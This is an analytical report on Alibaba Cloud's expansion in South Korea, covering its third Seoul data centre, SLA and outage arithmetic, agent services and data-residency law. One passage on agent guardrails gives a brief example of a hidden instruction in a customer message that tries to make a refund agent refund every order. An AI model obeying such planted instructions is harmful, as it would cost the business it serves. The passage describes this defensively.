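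The plans that 한 reported in November look like a response to these limits. NHN Cloud wants to run 100 megawatts by the end of 2027. Its three new facilities for which 한 gave a capacity are all far from Seoul: 20 megawatts in Pohang on the east coast, and 26 in Jangseong and 10 in Gwangju, both in the south-west. NHN Cloud is also taking extra space at data centres in Seoul and nearby Incheon for more than 1,700 of Nvidia's B300 chips. KT Cloud is to help build a 60-megawatt site in Gunsan on the west coast. It is also involved in a 50-megawatt project in Incheon, so the capital area isn't completely closed.

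The easiest way for a foreign provider with modest needs to enter Seoul is to rent a hall in a building that already has its power connection. Alibaba Cloud may well have done this, which would also explain how it could open two sites there in little more than a year. The limits matter more for what it does next, because ordinary servers for shops and games fit into a rented hall, but a GPU cluster on the scale of Factory X Seoul needs far more power. Alibaba Cloud would have to compete for that power with KT, Naver and NHN, or go to the provinces as they are doing.

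### Whether lower prices can win customers

Alibaba Cloud competes with bigger rivals on price, mainly for small companies and start-ups. The Fair Trade Commission's survey of cloud customers suggests that this will be difficult. Of the companies that replied, 79.9% spent more than 60% of their cloud budget with a single provider. The three most common reasons they gave were quality (42.9%), a wide range of services (40.2%) and reputation (38.6%), rather than price.

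Only 20.1% of the companies also said their cloud costs were easy to predict. About half of the companies blamed complicated price lists, and about half blamed the amount of data they would have to transmit, which depends on how many people visit a site and what they do there. A virtual machine with a lower hourly price can therefore lead to a higher total bill. Providers generally let customers bring data in for free but charge them to take it out, so customers who switch providers generally have to pay the old one to move their data.

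In an invented example, a shop pays its current provider 10 million won a month, and Alibaba Cloud offers the same machines for 20% less, a saving of 2 million won a month. Moving the data out costs 2 million won. Engineers also have to adapt the shop's software to a different database service, test everything and run both systems side by side for a while, which costs another 30 million won. The shop needs 16 months to recover the total of 32 million won, and it risks something breaking during the move. With a 10% discount, it would need 32 months.

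A start-up with no existing system pays none of these costs and saves from the first month. The price argument is therefore much stronger for new companies than for established ones, which suits Alibaba Cloud because it has long sought start-ups as customers. But start-ups have small bills, many of them fail, and AWS, Microsoft and Google also offer free credits to attract them.

The regulator's study points to another difficulty. Customers who can't judge quality in advance and can't easily leave rely on a provider's reputation, and they may take a low market share as a bad sign. But the large foreign providers in South Korea sell mostly through management firms, and the study found that customers often switch between these firms while staying on the same cloud. Alibaba Cloud has about 20 partners in the country, out of some 12,000 worldwide, and the biggest of them, Megazone, also sells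 AWS. Megazone can offer Alibaba Cloud as a second provider without asking customers to leave their first, which is probably the more realistic way for Alibaba Cloud to win them.

### Qwen in South Korea

Alibaba's AI models may have a better chance in South Korea than its servers, because developers can try Qwen without signing a contract or moving any data. The 3 billion downloads that the company cites are worldwide and include automated downloads, so they don't show how widely the models are used in South Korea. The evidence from South Korea is limited to individual cases. At the August launch, the AI company Zendive showed how it had built Alibaba's image and video models into its platform for AI agents. Naver Z runs its virtual-world app Zepeto on Alibaba's infrastructure, making it the second company in the Naver group, after Snow, to buy from a competitor of Naver Cloud.

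Naver Cloud's own use of Qwen led to a dispute. The science ministry's independent AI foundation model project supports South Korean teams building their own large models, so that the country doesn't have to depend on foreign ones. Naver Cloud entered a model that could process images as well as text. Its vision encoder, which turns images into numbers the language model can use, came from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, including the trained weights. Naver Cloud acknowledged this when outside developers noticed the similarity, but argued that the core of the model was its own work and that reusing a standard component was sensible engineering. In January 2026 the ministry dropped the company from the project because its model didn't meet the ministry's standard of independence.

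Other entrants also faced accusations of borrowing from Chinese models. The disagreement was partly about definitions. Almost every developer builds on published research and open software, and few people would object to a team that copied the design of a Qwen model and trained it from scratch. Using the trained weights is different, because another developer has already done the expensive training and the team may not know what data went into it. But Naver Cloud's argument also had merit. If the aim is a useful model, training a new vision encoder to do the same job as a free one is a poor use of scarce GPUs.

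In October, Bae defined sovereignty in AI as the ability to decide how a system is built, run and changed, and said a country could use foreign chips and models without giving that up. By this standard, a South Korean company that runs Qwen on its own machines keeps control, because Alibaba can't withdraw weights the company has already downloaded. A company that uses Qwen through Alibaba Cloud has less control, since Alibaba sets the price and can change or retire the model. Running Qwen independently therefore better addresses South Korean worries about dependence, but it brings Alibaba Cloud no revenue.

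## 18 August 2026: the third data centre opens

Alibaba Cloud presented its third Seoul site to reporters on the morning of 18 August at the Josun Palace, a hotel in Gangnam. Asia Business Daily reported that Yoon Yongjun explained the decision to open another data centre only a year after the last one as a "proactive investment" that took account of rising demand in South Korea and the demand the company expected over the next year.

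Alibaba Cloud therefore built at least some of the capacity for customers it didn't yet have. Building early makes sense because leasing space and installing servers take months, and a provider that runs out of room has to turn customers away.

The timing suggests that sales at the second site had little to do with the decision to open a third. On 24 September 2025, less than three months after the second site opened, Alibaba Cloud (2025) announced that it would add a data centre in South Korea "in the coming year". The same plan covered Brazil, France, the Netherlands, Mexico, Japan, Malaysia and Dubai. By the end of August 2026 the company had opened new sites in at least six of these eight places. The Brazilian region opened ten days after the Seoul site, according to w.media's *Alibaba Cloud's first South American region goes online in Brazil* (2026).

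The company also gave much the same reason at each opening. When it opened a region in Johor, Malaysia, in June, Alibaba Cloud (2026) cited the country's growing demand for cloud and AI services. When it opened its fifth Japanese data centre nine days later, it cited "accelerating demand", though it was more specific, naming retail, gaming, entertainment and manufacturing. South Korean demand may be as strong as Yoon claimed, but the company would probably have cited it even if it were weaker.

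The services at the new site are also fairly standard. They cover computing, storage, networks, security, databases, cloud-native tools and containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. The Johor list is the same but adds tools for analysing very large amounts of data. 한 also reported that extra points of connection to the network would reduce delay. Delay within one city is already low, and bringing a server ten kilometres closer cuts only about a tenth of a millisecond from each round trip. The extra connections may help more if they give some customers' traffic a more direct route.

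The company didn't disclose the site's size, processing capacity, cost or chips. On cost, it said only that the site was part of the group's 380 billion yuan plan. Six days earlier, it had started renting out units of 64 linked AI chips of its own design, first in Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, according to Securities Times' *阿里云官宣* (2026). A press conference about AI would have been an obvious place to mention any similar machines in Seoul, so the omission is weak evidence that the site holds mostly ordinary servers.

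### Two addresses for three data centres

Alibaba Cloud may not own any of its Seoul buildings. The best evidence comes from the British standards body BSI, which has certified the company's information security management since 2012. BSI describes the certified activity as running cloud data centres "based on third-party IDC". IDC stands for internet data centre, a common term in China and South Korea for a building whose owner rents space, power and network links to other companies.

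That description can't be true of every site, because BSI's list of certified addresses includes campuses in China that carry Alibaba's name. But many of the addresses outside China include another operator's name, such as NEC near Tokyo, NTT in Jakarta, Digital Realty in Woking, England, and DayOne in Johor. The company seems to normally rent its sites abroad.

The list has two addresses in Seoul, one in Mapo, in the west of the city, and the other at 78 Gasan-ro 9-gil in Geumcheon, in the south-west. It doesn't name an operator for either. SK Broadband, part of the same SK Group as Alibaba Cloud's first South Korean partner, runs a large data centre at number 80 on the same street, according to Data Center Map's *SK Broadband IDC Gasan Center*. Number 78 could be another entrance to that building, an annex, or a neighbouring building with a different owner.

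Even if Alibaba Cloud is SK Broadband's tenant, the building's floor area of 69,300 square metres doesn't show how much computing capacity Alibaba Cloud has there, because SK Broadband rents out everything from part of a cabinet to a whole suite.

BSI lists only two addresses in Seoul, although the company has three data centres there. The list is recent enough to include two addresses in Brazil and five in Japan, one of them labelled AZ5, presumably the fifth Tokyo zone, which opened in June 2026. BSI may not have added the third Seoul site yet, or the site may share an address with one of the first two. The first explanation is more likely, because the company has one address for each zone in Japan. A customer who wants to spread a system over all three sites should still ask whether any of them share an address, since two data centres in one compound could be exposed to the same fire or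 flood.

If Alibaba Cloud rents the space, the third data centre is a smaller commitment than building its own. The company would pay for servers and rent but not for the building, and could leave when the lease ends.

### How the count came to 104 zones

At the launch, Alibaba Cloud said it had 104 zones in 30 regions worldwide. In June, when it opened the Johor region, it had claimed 104 zones in 32 regions. If both counts were correct, the company had two fewer regions and the same number of zones after opening the Seoul data centre.

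Chinese coverage made the August figure look like a forecast that included sites not yet open. ifeng's *阿里云韩国第三数据中心上线，全球基础设施将达104个可用区* (2026) reported that the network would reach 104 zones once the current round of expansion was complete, and TechNode also used the future tense.

The figures add up without any such sites, though, once the two regions marked as closing on the company's July list are left out.

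| Step in 2026 | Regions | Zones |
|---|---|---|
| Company's total at the Johor opening, 9 June | 32 | 104 |
| Fifth Tokyo data centre opens, 18 June (matches the July list) | 32 | 105 |
| Leave out the two regions due to close | 30 | 103 |
| Third Seoul data centre opens, 18 August (matches the company's total) | 30 | 104 |

This assumes that each new data centre in Tokyo and Seoul counted as one zone, and that the company had stopped counting the two closing regions by August. Both assumptions are plausible, and the result matches the published totals exactly. The total also seems to exclude Brazil, which Securities Times mentioned separately as a further plan. So 104 was probably the actual number of zones at launch, and the "round of expansion" ended with Seoul.

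Both totals are therefore 104 because two closures offset two openings. The Edge Singapore reported 87 zones in 29 regions in June 2025, so the company gained 17 zones in 14 months but, after closures, only one region. Much of the growth came from adding sites where it already had some, as in Seoul.

### Six services for building and guarding AI agents

Yoon told reporters that developing AI applications and agents would become more important than the AI models themselves. He also contrasted Alibaba's open models with its competitors' closed ones. Since anyone can download Qwen and run it elsewhere, Alibaba Cloud needs to sell customers something besides the model. An agent that depends on several Alibaba Cloud services may be much harder to move to another provider than the model alone.

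Alibaba Cloud had presented agent products to customers outside China on 26 May, at its first international Qwen Conference in Singapore, according to its *Model, AI infrastructure updates, AI-native platform and agent products released* (2026). Two weeks later, at the Johor opening, it gave one-line descriptions of six agent services, which were also part of the Seoul launch. A shop's refund agent, for example, shows where each service would fit.

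AgentRun is a platform for building agents. A developer would use a tool like this to connect the model to the shop's orders and payments and to define which steps the agent may take. STAROps is for operations, which means monitoring running software, finding out why it fails and fixing it. Alibaba Cloud calls STAROps "intelligent", so AI presumably does part of this work. If the refund agent suddenly took a minute for each reply, the shop's engineers would look for the cause in STAROps.

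ACS Agent Sandbox gives agents an environment where they can run programs without affecting anything outside it. ACS is Alibaba's service for running containers. Agents need a sandbox because they often write code and run it before anyone has checked it. Alibaba Cloud promises hardware-level isolation, which generally means that the processor helps the operating system keep programs apart. This matters on a public cloud, where a faulty agent may share a physical server with another company's systems. Alibaba Cloud also claims that the sandbox makes agents cheaper to run, but it gave no figure.

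Alibaba Cloud says AI Security Guardrails 2.0 detects risks "end-to-end". Guardrails are usually filters on a model's inputs and outputs. They might block a buyer's message containing a hidden instruction to refund every order, or an answer that contains another buyer's address. No such filter catches everything, and Alibaba Cloud didn't publish a detection rate with its description.

It calls Agent Security Center an integrated defence platform for agents. This overlaps with the guardrails, and the one-line descriptions don't make the boundary clear. Products with similar names typically show a company which agents it is running, what data and programs each can reach, and where the weak points are. For the refund agent, the most useful warning might be that it is allowed to pay out any amount.

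Agentic SOC uses AI agents to do some of the alert sorting and investigation in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches a company's systems for attacks. Much of a SOC's work is sorting through alerts, most of which are false alarms. A company could use the service even if it had no other agents.

Four of the six services, counting the sandbox, are mainly about security. Alibaba Cloud evidently expects that fear of what agents might do will be a serious obstacle to selling them.

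### Launched in Seoul or still planned

Accounts of the launch disagree on whether these services were available. Yicai, citing Alibaba Cloud, reported that the company launched its agent services alongside the data centre. But Asia Business Daily reported in *Alibaba Cloud Launches Korea's Third Data Center* (2026) only that the company "plans to expand" them in South Korea. 한 also described a plan, as did SAPinsider (2026), a publication for users of SAP's business software. The industry service MarkLines reported both in *Alibaba Cloud launches third data center in South Korea*, describing a rollout alongside the opening and six services that the site "will also deploy".

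The plan is the safer reading, although Yicai's wording is too definite for the difference to be just careless translation. In June the company promised Malaysia the same six services for the second half of the year, and ten days after the Seoul launch its agent services for Brazil were also only planned. It seems unlikely that Seoul got all six on opening day when Johor, with two new data centres, did not yet have them.

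Both accounts could also be true in a limited sense. A company can start selling a service to South Korean customers while running it in Singapore or another region. It would then be correct to say the service "launched in South Korea", but customers who selected Seoul as their region might not find it. A plan to "expand" services could also mean that some were already on sale.

The company has still not made clear in its public statements which of the six services a customer could run in the Seoul region in December 2026. This matters most for the security services. A filter that checks every message to an agent has to read those messages, so a customer who chose Seoul to keep personal data in the country would need to know where the filter runs. Buyers should therefore check each service separately rather than assume that all six are available in Seoul.

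### Gendive and Zepeto

Gendive, one of the two South Korean customers in the launch coverage, sells AI agents. The company, whose name some reports spell Zendive or Zendaive, is based in the south-western city of Gwangju. Its chief executive, Ham Min-hyuk, appeared at the press conference with Yoon. Gendive's product DevDive lets companies automate work such as analysing documents and producing pictures and video, with little or no programming. It uses two of Alibaba's models, Wan and HappyHorse. Asia Business Daily described HappyHorse as an image model, but Alibaba Cloud listed it among its video models in June.

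Gendive is a better example of demand for Alibaba's models than for its agent services. DevDive is a platform for building automated work, so it already does some of what AgentRun is supposed to do. None of the launch reports mentioned Gendive using AgentRun or any of the other five services. At the Johor opening, Alibaba Cloud presented two Malaysian companies, Morphyx.io and TabSpace.ai, that use the same video models through its Model Studio service. Gendive could presumably have done the same without any Alibaba Cloud data centre in Seoul.

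Naver Z has more use for servers close to its users. According to Yicai, its app Zepeto uses Alibaba's infrastructure to generate 3D avatars and let people interact in real time. Users notice short delays when moving an avatar that they wouldn't notice when waiting for a finished video. Alibaba Cloud said its infrastructure supports Zepeto's Asian market, but didn't say which cloud regions the app uses. If most of the Zepeto traffic Alibaba handles comes from Southeast Asia, much of the processing may happen in Singapore or Jakarta.

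Zepeto is a well-known app, so winning even part of its business is a success for Alibaba Cloud. But the coverage gives no spending figures for either customer and doesn't report that either signed up because of the new site.

### Small firms first, banks and public bodies later

Alibaba Cloud's sales plan for South Korea relies on local partners. Two of them, MegazoneSoft and Team Sparta, advise individual customers and offer packages for particular industries. Team Sparta, which became a partner recently, is known in South Korea for its online programming courses, and 한 described it as an "AI-native" company. It could reach people who are just starting to build software. Alibaba Cloud also plans to hire more staff in the country.

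Alibaba Cloud is still mainly targeting small and medium-sized companies and start-ups. Yoon described it as the best partner for moving to the cloud or developing an AI application "at minimal cost". The coverage of his remarks includes no prices to compare with those of AWS or Naver, and no mention of an opening offer like the $1 million in credits that came with the first site in 2022.

These customers are an odd match for a third data centre that the company justified mainly on reliability. A start-up that chose Alibaba Cloud for its low prices may well run everything on one server in one zone, and won't want to pay for copies in two more. Small firms need the extra capacity only if the first two sites are filling up, and the company hasn't disclosed whether they are.

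Banks and public bodies would have more use for three sites, since they run systems that must not stop and can afford to duplicate them. 한 reported that Alibaba Cloud wants to expand into both sectors later, but gave no date. This is a change in the company's tone on the public sector since June 2025, though it still did not announce an application for CSAP certification.

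## What a third site changes when something fails

Alibaba Cloud's main argument for the third site was reliability, and it backed this up by raising its SLA for South Korea from 99.95% to 99.99%. That cuts the downtime allowed in a year from 4.38 hours to about 53 minutes. Four months before the launch, part of one of the company's two Seoul sites was out of service for more than ten hours.

### Which products the 99.99% covers

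The launch coverage gave the availability figure for the whole South Korean region, but Alibaba Cloud's contracts set a separate figure for each product. In its *Elastic Compute Service (ECS) Service Level Agreement*, the company promises 99.975% availability for a single virtual machine and 99.995% for machines in at least two zones. *SLA improvement for ApsaraDB RDS instances deployed across multiple zones* (2025) raised the figure for the company's main database service to 99.995% across two zones and 99.997% across three or more. The *Container Service for Kubernetes Service Level Agreement* (2023) covers Kubernetes, software that spreads containers over many machines and restarts those that fail. Its availability figure depends on how many zones the region has.

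The table converts these promises, and two others, into minutes of permitted downtime in a 30-day month.

| Product | One zone | Two zones | Three or more zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machines | 10.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Databases (MySQL, PostgreSQL) | no figure | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Kubernetes clusters | 216 | 216 | 21.6 |
| Load balancers | 432 | 21.6 | 21.6 |
| Standard file storage | 4.3 | 4.3 | 2.2 |

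None of these products goes from 99.95% to 99.99% when a region gains a third zone. A customer with virtual machines in both of the older Seoul zones already had a stricter promise than the one announced in August. According to Alibaba Cloud, its virtual machine contract used the same two percentages until December 2019, 99.95% for one zone and 99.99% for several, but the match may be a coincidence. The company might have a regional average in mind, or separate terms for South Korea. Buyers are safer relying on the contract for each product.

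If the 2023 terms still apply, Kubernetes gains by far the most, with permitted downtime cut to a tenth. The third zone doesn't change the contract terms for virtual machines or for load balancers, which share incoming traffic among several machines. Storage should improve, but it hadn't by 24 August, when Alibaba Cloud's *Overview of storage redundancy types* still listed Seoul at 99.99% availability, alongside regions with two zones. Every region listed at 99.995% had three or more.

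Most systems need several products at once. If a shop's website goes down whenever its load balancer, virtual machines or database does, the downtime allowed for each product adds up to about 25 minutes a month, even across three zones. That is roughly 99.94% availability, lower than the region's figure before the third site opened.

### What counts as downtime, and what the customer gets back

Alibaba Cloud counts a virtual machine as down when it loses its connection for more than a minute. It counts downtime against its 99.995% multi-zone promise only when all of a customer's machines in one zone and at least one in another are down at the same time. If Zone B fails while the customer's machines in Zone A keep running, there is no multi-zone downtime, however long B takes to recover. The customer can claim only for the machines in B, under the weaker promise for single machines. For its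 container service, Alibaba Cloud counts multi-zone downtime only when every instance in every zone is unavailable at once.

This is fairly reasonable, because a customer that has spread its work properly across sites should still be able to operate. But it means an extra site can make the promise easier to keep without any single site becoming more reliable.

The credits for downtime are small. If a virtual machine that costs 100,000 won a month is down for ten hours, its availability for the month is 98.6% and the customer gets 25,000 won off a later bill. A full refund requires more than 36 hours of downtime. The customer has to file a claim within 60 days of the end of the month, with logs and the identity of each affected machine. They then have to use the credit within two months. A company with three or four small servers may well decide that the claim isn't worth an engineer's time.

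The contract also excludes earthquakes, telecoms failures and faults in equipment that doesn't belong to Alibaba Cloud. The last exclusion could matter in Seoul. If the company rents its halls there, as BSI's description of its business suggests, the cooling and backup power probably belong to the landlord. A strict reading of the clause would then rule out credits for some of the most likely causes of a long outage. Alibaba Cloud hasn't always read it strictly, and it promised compensation under its SLAs when cooling failed in a Hong Kong building run by the telecoms company PCCW (Alibaba Cloud, 2022, *The refrigeration equipment failure in the PCCW IDC site caused the Anomaly*).

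### A night without part of Zone B

On 21 April 2026, at 20:06 Beijing time, Alibaba Cloud detected a fault in the cooling system of a data centre suite in Seoul's Zone B. Its engineers began moving customers' work and shutting down equipment to protect it. According to the company's updates, collected in IsDown's *Partial Cloud Service Disruption in Korea (Seoul) Zone B* (2026), engineers had shut down the affected products by 22:25. Cooling was coming back by 03:56 the next morning, and network equipment was running again at 05:38, after which the company restored its services in stages. Pingoru's *Partial Cloud Service Disruption in Korea (Seoul) Zone B* (2026) put the whole outage at 10 hours and 19 minutes.

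That is nearly 12 years' worth of the downtime that 99.99% availability allows. The outage affected virtual machines, their disks and shared file storage, but only in part of one zone. A customer with a working copy in Zone A may have lost very little, but had no other zone to fall back on that night if Zone A failed too. The launch reports by Asia Business Daily, w.media and 한 don't mention the outage, although it was a much better argument for a third site than the SLA figure.

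Tencent Cloud also had a cooling failure at the data centre serving its Seoul Zone 2 at around the same time. Tencent said in its final notice, on 26 April, that the repair was complete (Pingoru, *Tencent Cloud incident*, 2026). The two companies may rent space in the same building, but neither notice confirms this. If they do, a customer with its main system on Alibaba and its backup on Tencent could have lost both.

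Pingoru has counted seven Alibaba Cloud outages since 26 June 2025, lasting 18 hours and 58 minutes in total. The overnight outage in Seoul accounts for more than half of that time. The count covers the company's whole network and relies on its status page, so it leaves out any failure the company didn't post there.

### Less capacity standing idle

A system that must keep running when a site fails needs enough spare capacity at the remaining sites to take over the lost work. With two sites, each can run at no more than half its capacity, because either may have to carry the whole load. With three, each can run at up to two thirds, because the remaining two would share the failed site's work. The total capacity required therefore falls from 2 times the load to 1.5 times.

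Suppose a shop needs 12 virtual machines at its busiest, even if one zone fails. With two zones, it has to rent 12 in each, or 24 in total. With three, it needs 6 in each, or 18 in total, which is a quarter fewer. A fourth zone would reduce the total only to 16. A shop that needs just one machine saves nothing from a third zone, because it can't put half a machine in each.

In this example, one failure leaves the shop with no spare capacity, so it has no protection against a second. Planning to rent replacement machines during an outage would also be risky. Alibaba Cloud's SLA covers the machines a customer already has but doesn't guarantee that new ones will be available, and many other customers may want them at the same time.

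The same arithmetic applies to Alibaba Cloud's own buildings only if they are similar in size. If two sites could each hold 10,000 servers and the third only 2,000, losing one of the large sites would leave space for 12,000 of the 22,000. The company could then fill its sites to about 55%, barely more than the 50% possible with two equal sites. Without the real sizes, outsiders can't tell how much spare capacity the new site adds.

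### Databases that need a majority

If a database has copies at two sites and the link between them breaks, neither site can detect whether the other has failed or is still taking orders. If both keep taking orders, they may sell the same last item to two people. Extra capacity doesn't solve this problem, so many databases accept a change only when a majority of copies confirm it. With three copies, two must confirm each change, so a copy that is cut off from the others stops accepting changes.

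When a database keeps three copies of its data across two sites, one site has two copies and the other has one. The database continues if the site with one copy fails, but stops if the site with two copies fails, because the remaining copy is a minority. A third site lets the customer put one copy in each, so the database continues if any one site fails.

If each site is down 0.1% of the time and failures are independent, the two-site database is down 0.1% of the time, or 8.8 hours a year. The three-site database stops only when at least two sites are down together. With *p* as the chance that a site is down, that is

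$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 \approx 3 \times (0.001)^2 = 0.000003,$$

or 0.0003%, about a minute and a half a year. The improvement is more than 300-fold. The 0.1% in this example is fairly realistic, because the April outage alone comes to about 0.1% of the time between Zone B's opening and the August launch. One partial outage is a thin basis for an estimate, though.

Kubernetes works this way. It keeps its records in a database called etcd, and Alibaba Cloud requires at least three copies of it. This is probably why the SLA for Kubernetes clusters depends so heavily on the region having three zones. Customers of AWS, Microsoft and Google in Seoul have for years been able to spread such databases over three zones.

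The gain is much smaller for databases that have one main copy and one standby. In principle, such a pair is down only when both sites are, which is 0.0001% of the time under the same assumptions and less than for the three-site majority. But the system also has to detect quickly and correctly that the main copy has failed. Under Alibaba Cloud's own promises, the third zone cuts permitted downtime by less than a minute a month for the databases in the table. The company evidently expects most of the remaining downtime to come from something other than the loss of a site.

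### Failures that reach several sites

The arithmetic above assumes that one site's failure has nothing to do with another's. Alibaba Cloud's outages show where this goes wrong.

Chillers failed in Zone C of Alibaba Cloud's Hong Kong region on the morning of 18 December 2022. Heat set off the sprinklers in one room, and nearly 11 hours passed before engineers could start restoring services (Qu, 2022, *Alibaba cloud services unit's review finds system breakdown a week ago*). Some customers were offline for more than 24 hours, and the cryptocurrency exchange OKX suspended withdrawals. The cooling failure was confined to one zone, but Alibaba Cloud acknowledged that it also affected the console and programming interface for the whole Hong Kong region, which customers use to start machines and change settings. Customers trying to start replacement machines in a healthy zone therefore had to use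 tools that weren't working properly.

On 12 November 2023, Alibaba Cloud's console and programming interface failed worldwide for about three and a half hours. w.media's *Alibaba Cloud outage sees apps taken offline* (2023) reported that the shopping platform Taobao and the workplace app DingTalk went down, though the company said most of its other cloud products kept running. Engineers fixed the problem by restarting services in batches, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba-Owned Apps Go Back Online After Technical Issue at Alibaba Cloud*. Vonng, an engineer who blogs about cloud services, argued that a power failure affects at most one zone and a network failure at most one region, so the cause had to be something all regions share. Vonng's best guess, which fits the pattern of failures well, was the service that checks logins and permissions.

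Just over two weeks later, customers in mainland China, Hong Kong and the United States lost access to their database management tools for 1 hour and 42 minutes, based on the times in Data Center Dynamics' *Alibaba Cloud hit by outage, second in a month* (2023). More sites in Seoul would not have prevented either 2023 outage.

Even a rare shared failure takes away most of the benefit in the database example. If faulty shared software stops every site for 0.01% of the time, or 53 minutes a year, the two-site database is down about 0.11% of the time and the three-site database about 0.0103%. The third site now cuts downtime by a factor of about ten instead of 300. Nearly all the remaining downtime comes from the shared software, so a fourth or fifth site would hardly help.

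The three sites are also in the same city, so even with separate power connections, they all depend on the grid that supplies greater Seoul. Backup generators can cover a blackout if they start and the fuel lasts. A heatwave would strain the cooling at every site at once, and a large earthquake could damage all of them. Alibaba Cloud warns that data spread over several zones becomes inaccessible if the whole region fails, and recommends keeping a copy in another region. It has no other region in South Korea, so customers who want that copy to stay in the country still have to keep it outside Alibaba Cloud.

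### Fires, and who recovered from them

Separate buildings offer the best protection against fire. On 10 September 2024, lithium-ion batteries caught fire in a Digital Realty building in Singapore that housed part of Alibaba Cloud's Zone C. IsDown's *Is Alibaba Cloud Down?* shows that Alibaba Cloud detected network problems at 10:20 that morning. Some customers waited days to get their systems back because the building was unsafe to enter and water had got into the equipment. A separate failure in the same zone that April had affected virtual machines, databases and other services.

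South Korea has had two battery fires with wider consequences. The first, on 15 October 2022, was at a data centre in Pangyo, just south of Seoul, run by SK C&C, Alibaba Cloud's first big partner in the country. It cut off KakaoTalk, the messaging app that most South Koreans use, and its owner Kakao needed more than five days to restore everything. Kakao had servers elsewhere, but kept important tools for managing its systems and switching between sites only in Pangyo. Naver, which also had servers in the building, recovered much faster.

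The second fire, on 26 September 2025, started at the government's National Information Resources Service in Daejeon while workers were moving batteries. More than 600 public systems went offline, and many took weeks to return. Civil servants also lost the contents of a shared online drive that had no backup outside the building. The agency had other data centres, but many of its systems had no working copy there.

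These building failures lasted from ten hours to several weeks, while the two 2023 software failures ended within four hours. The third site therefore protects against the longest outages, but not against failures in shared software. This protection requires the sites to be in separate buildings, which is in some doubt because BSI lists only two Seoul addresses for Alibaba Cloud.

### What customers have to set up

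Customers whose virtual machines are all in Zone A are no safer than before. Existing machines can't change zone, so to use the third site these customers have to create new ones there, after checking that it offers each product they use.

The shop in the earlier example would put six virtual machines in each zone, behind a load balancer that runs in more than one zone. Alibaba Cloud promises only 99% availability for a load balancer in a single zone, so using one could undo the benefit of spreading the machines across zones.

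The cheapest database edition has no standby, according to Alibaba Cloud's *High availability and disaster recovery design* (2026). The next edition up has a main copy and a standby, which the customer can place in different zones at no extra charge. Spreading a database over three zones requires the more complex Cluster Edition. If the main copy's zone fails, a database spread across zones switches to another zone automatically. Alibaba Cloud says customers who chose a single zone have to wait for the repair or switch by hand to a copy they have prepared elsewhere.

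Alibaba Cloud keeps files within one zone unless the customer turns on zone-redundant storage. If that zone failed, the shop could still have machines running in the other two but be unable to show any product photos. The shop also needs ordinary backups, because if an employee deletes the order table by mistake, the database will delete it in all three zones.

A failure in Jakarta, where Alibaba Cloud has three zones, gives some idea of what a prepared customer can expect. When a network line to Zone B failed on 28 July 2026, databases and message services set up for high availability switched over automatically within about 10 minutes, according to IsDown's *Network Access Abnormality for Some Cloud Products in Zone B, Indonesia (Jakarta)* (2026). That is much faster than waiting for the line to be restored, but more than twice the 4.3 minutes of downtime a month that 99.99% availability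 allows.

The shop should therefore practise a failover by switching off its machines in one zone on a quiet night and checking that customers can still pay. It should also try this without opening Alibaba Cloud's console, because an outage like those in Hong Kong or in November 2023 could block any recovery that depends on an engineer logging in to start new machines.

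## Where customers' data is kept and who can demand it

Alibaba Cloud has given two different accounts of what keeps South Korean customers' data in the country. At the June 2025 briefing, Lim Jongjin, a solutions architect at the company, said that K-ISMS, South Korea's certification of an organisation's information security management, prohibited the transfer of Korean data overseas, according to The Asia Business Daily. In August 2026 Yoon Yongjun promised only that data would not leave without the customer's consent, but consent could not permit a transfer if K-ISMS prohibited it.

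### What K-ISMS covers

*ISMS-P*, from South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, lists 80 criteria for K-ISMS certification. Sixteen concern how an organisation manages security, such as how it assesses risks, and 64 concern protective measures, including physical security, access control, encryption and disaster recovery. None of these categories deals with the country where an organisation keeps its data. A broader certification, also called ISMS-P, adds 22 criteria on personal data, including how an organisation passes it to others.

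Alibaba Cloud announced only K-ISMS certification. In its press release, Alibaba Cloud (2023) said the certification covered its data centre infrastructure in South Korea and didn't mention any duty to keep data there. Lim may have meant something narrower, since auditors check systems as the company describes them. If Alibaba Cloud described a Seoul region that sends nothing abroad, it would presumably have to run it that way, but this would be its own commitment, which it could change.

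The certificate is also due for renewal in December 2026. Alibaba Cloud got it in December 2023, and K-ISMS certification lasts three years, with an audit every year, according to Microsoft. The company had one site in Seoul then and now has three, so customers who rely on K-ISMS should check that the new certificate covers all of them.

K-ISMS certification may become harder to get. After data leaks at certified companies, the government planned tougher audits, according to a summary for clients by the law firm Shin & Kim. The main audit had consisted mostly of five days of checking documents and samples. Under the plan, auditors would inspect core systems on site and, in high-risk cases, simulate break-ins to find weaknesses. A company with serious defects could lose its certificate. Certification is evidence of reasonable security management, but the leaks show that it does not guarantee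 that data is secure.

### When data may leave the country

South Korea's main privacy law, the Personal Information Protection Act, sets conditions for sending personal data abroad but doesn't require companies to keep it in the country. *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (Chung, Han and colleagues, 2025) lists separate laws that are stricter about particular kinds of data.

| Kind of data | Rule |
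|---|---|
| Electronic medical records | No storage outside South Korea |
| Certain map data | Licence needed to send it abroad |
| National core technology | Approval or advance report needed to export it |
| Financial customers' ID numbers and personal credit information, when processed in the cloud | Systems must be in South Korea |
| Data that public bodies process in the cloud | Must be in South Korea |

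A company has two practical ways to send most other personal data abroad. It can tell the people concerned and get their separate consent. If it only needs a foreign firm to store or process the data on its behalf, it can disclose this in its privacy policy instead. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes three other legal grounds, but they are of little use to Alibaba Cloud. South Korea has no treaty or law specifically permitting such transfers, the PIPC had not yet certified any foreign recipient, and it had recognised only the EU's data protection, not China's or Singapore's, as equivalent to South Korea's.

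Yoon's promise therefore concerns the consent of the customer, meaning the company renting the servers, while the Act protects the people in that company's records. A Seoul shop could agree to let Alibaba Cloud copy its orders to Tokyo, but it would still have to tell its shoppers through its privacy policy or ask for their consent. Yoon did not say whether Alibaba Cloud would ask customers to consent to each transfer or rely on a clause in the terms they accept when they open an account.

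The PIPC can also order a company to stop sending data abroad if the company has broken the transfer rules, or if the recipient or its country protects the data poorly and people have been harmed or are at serious risk of harm. A company that depends on a server in another country could therefore have to rebuild its system at short notice.

### An engineer abroad looks at a server in Seoul

If an engineer in Hangzhou, where Alibaba has its headquarters, opens a Seoul shop's order table to find a database fault, this is a transfer of data abroad under South Korean law, even if no file moves to China. The Act's definition covers "provision (including inquiry)", processing on someone's behalf, and storage, according to the English text on Prighter's *Cross-Border Transfer of Personal Information*. Ko and colleagues also advise that access from abroad counts. An engineer who restarts a server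 without being able to read its data probably doesn't make a transfer.

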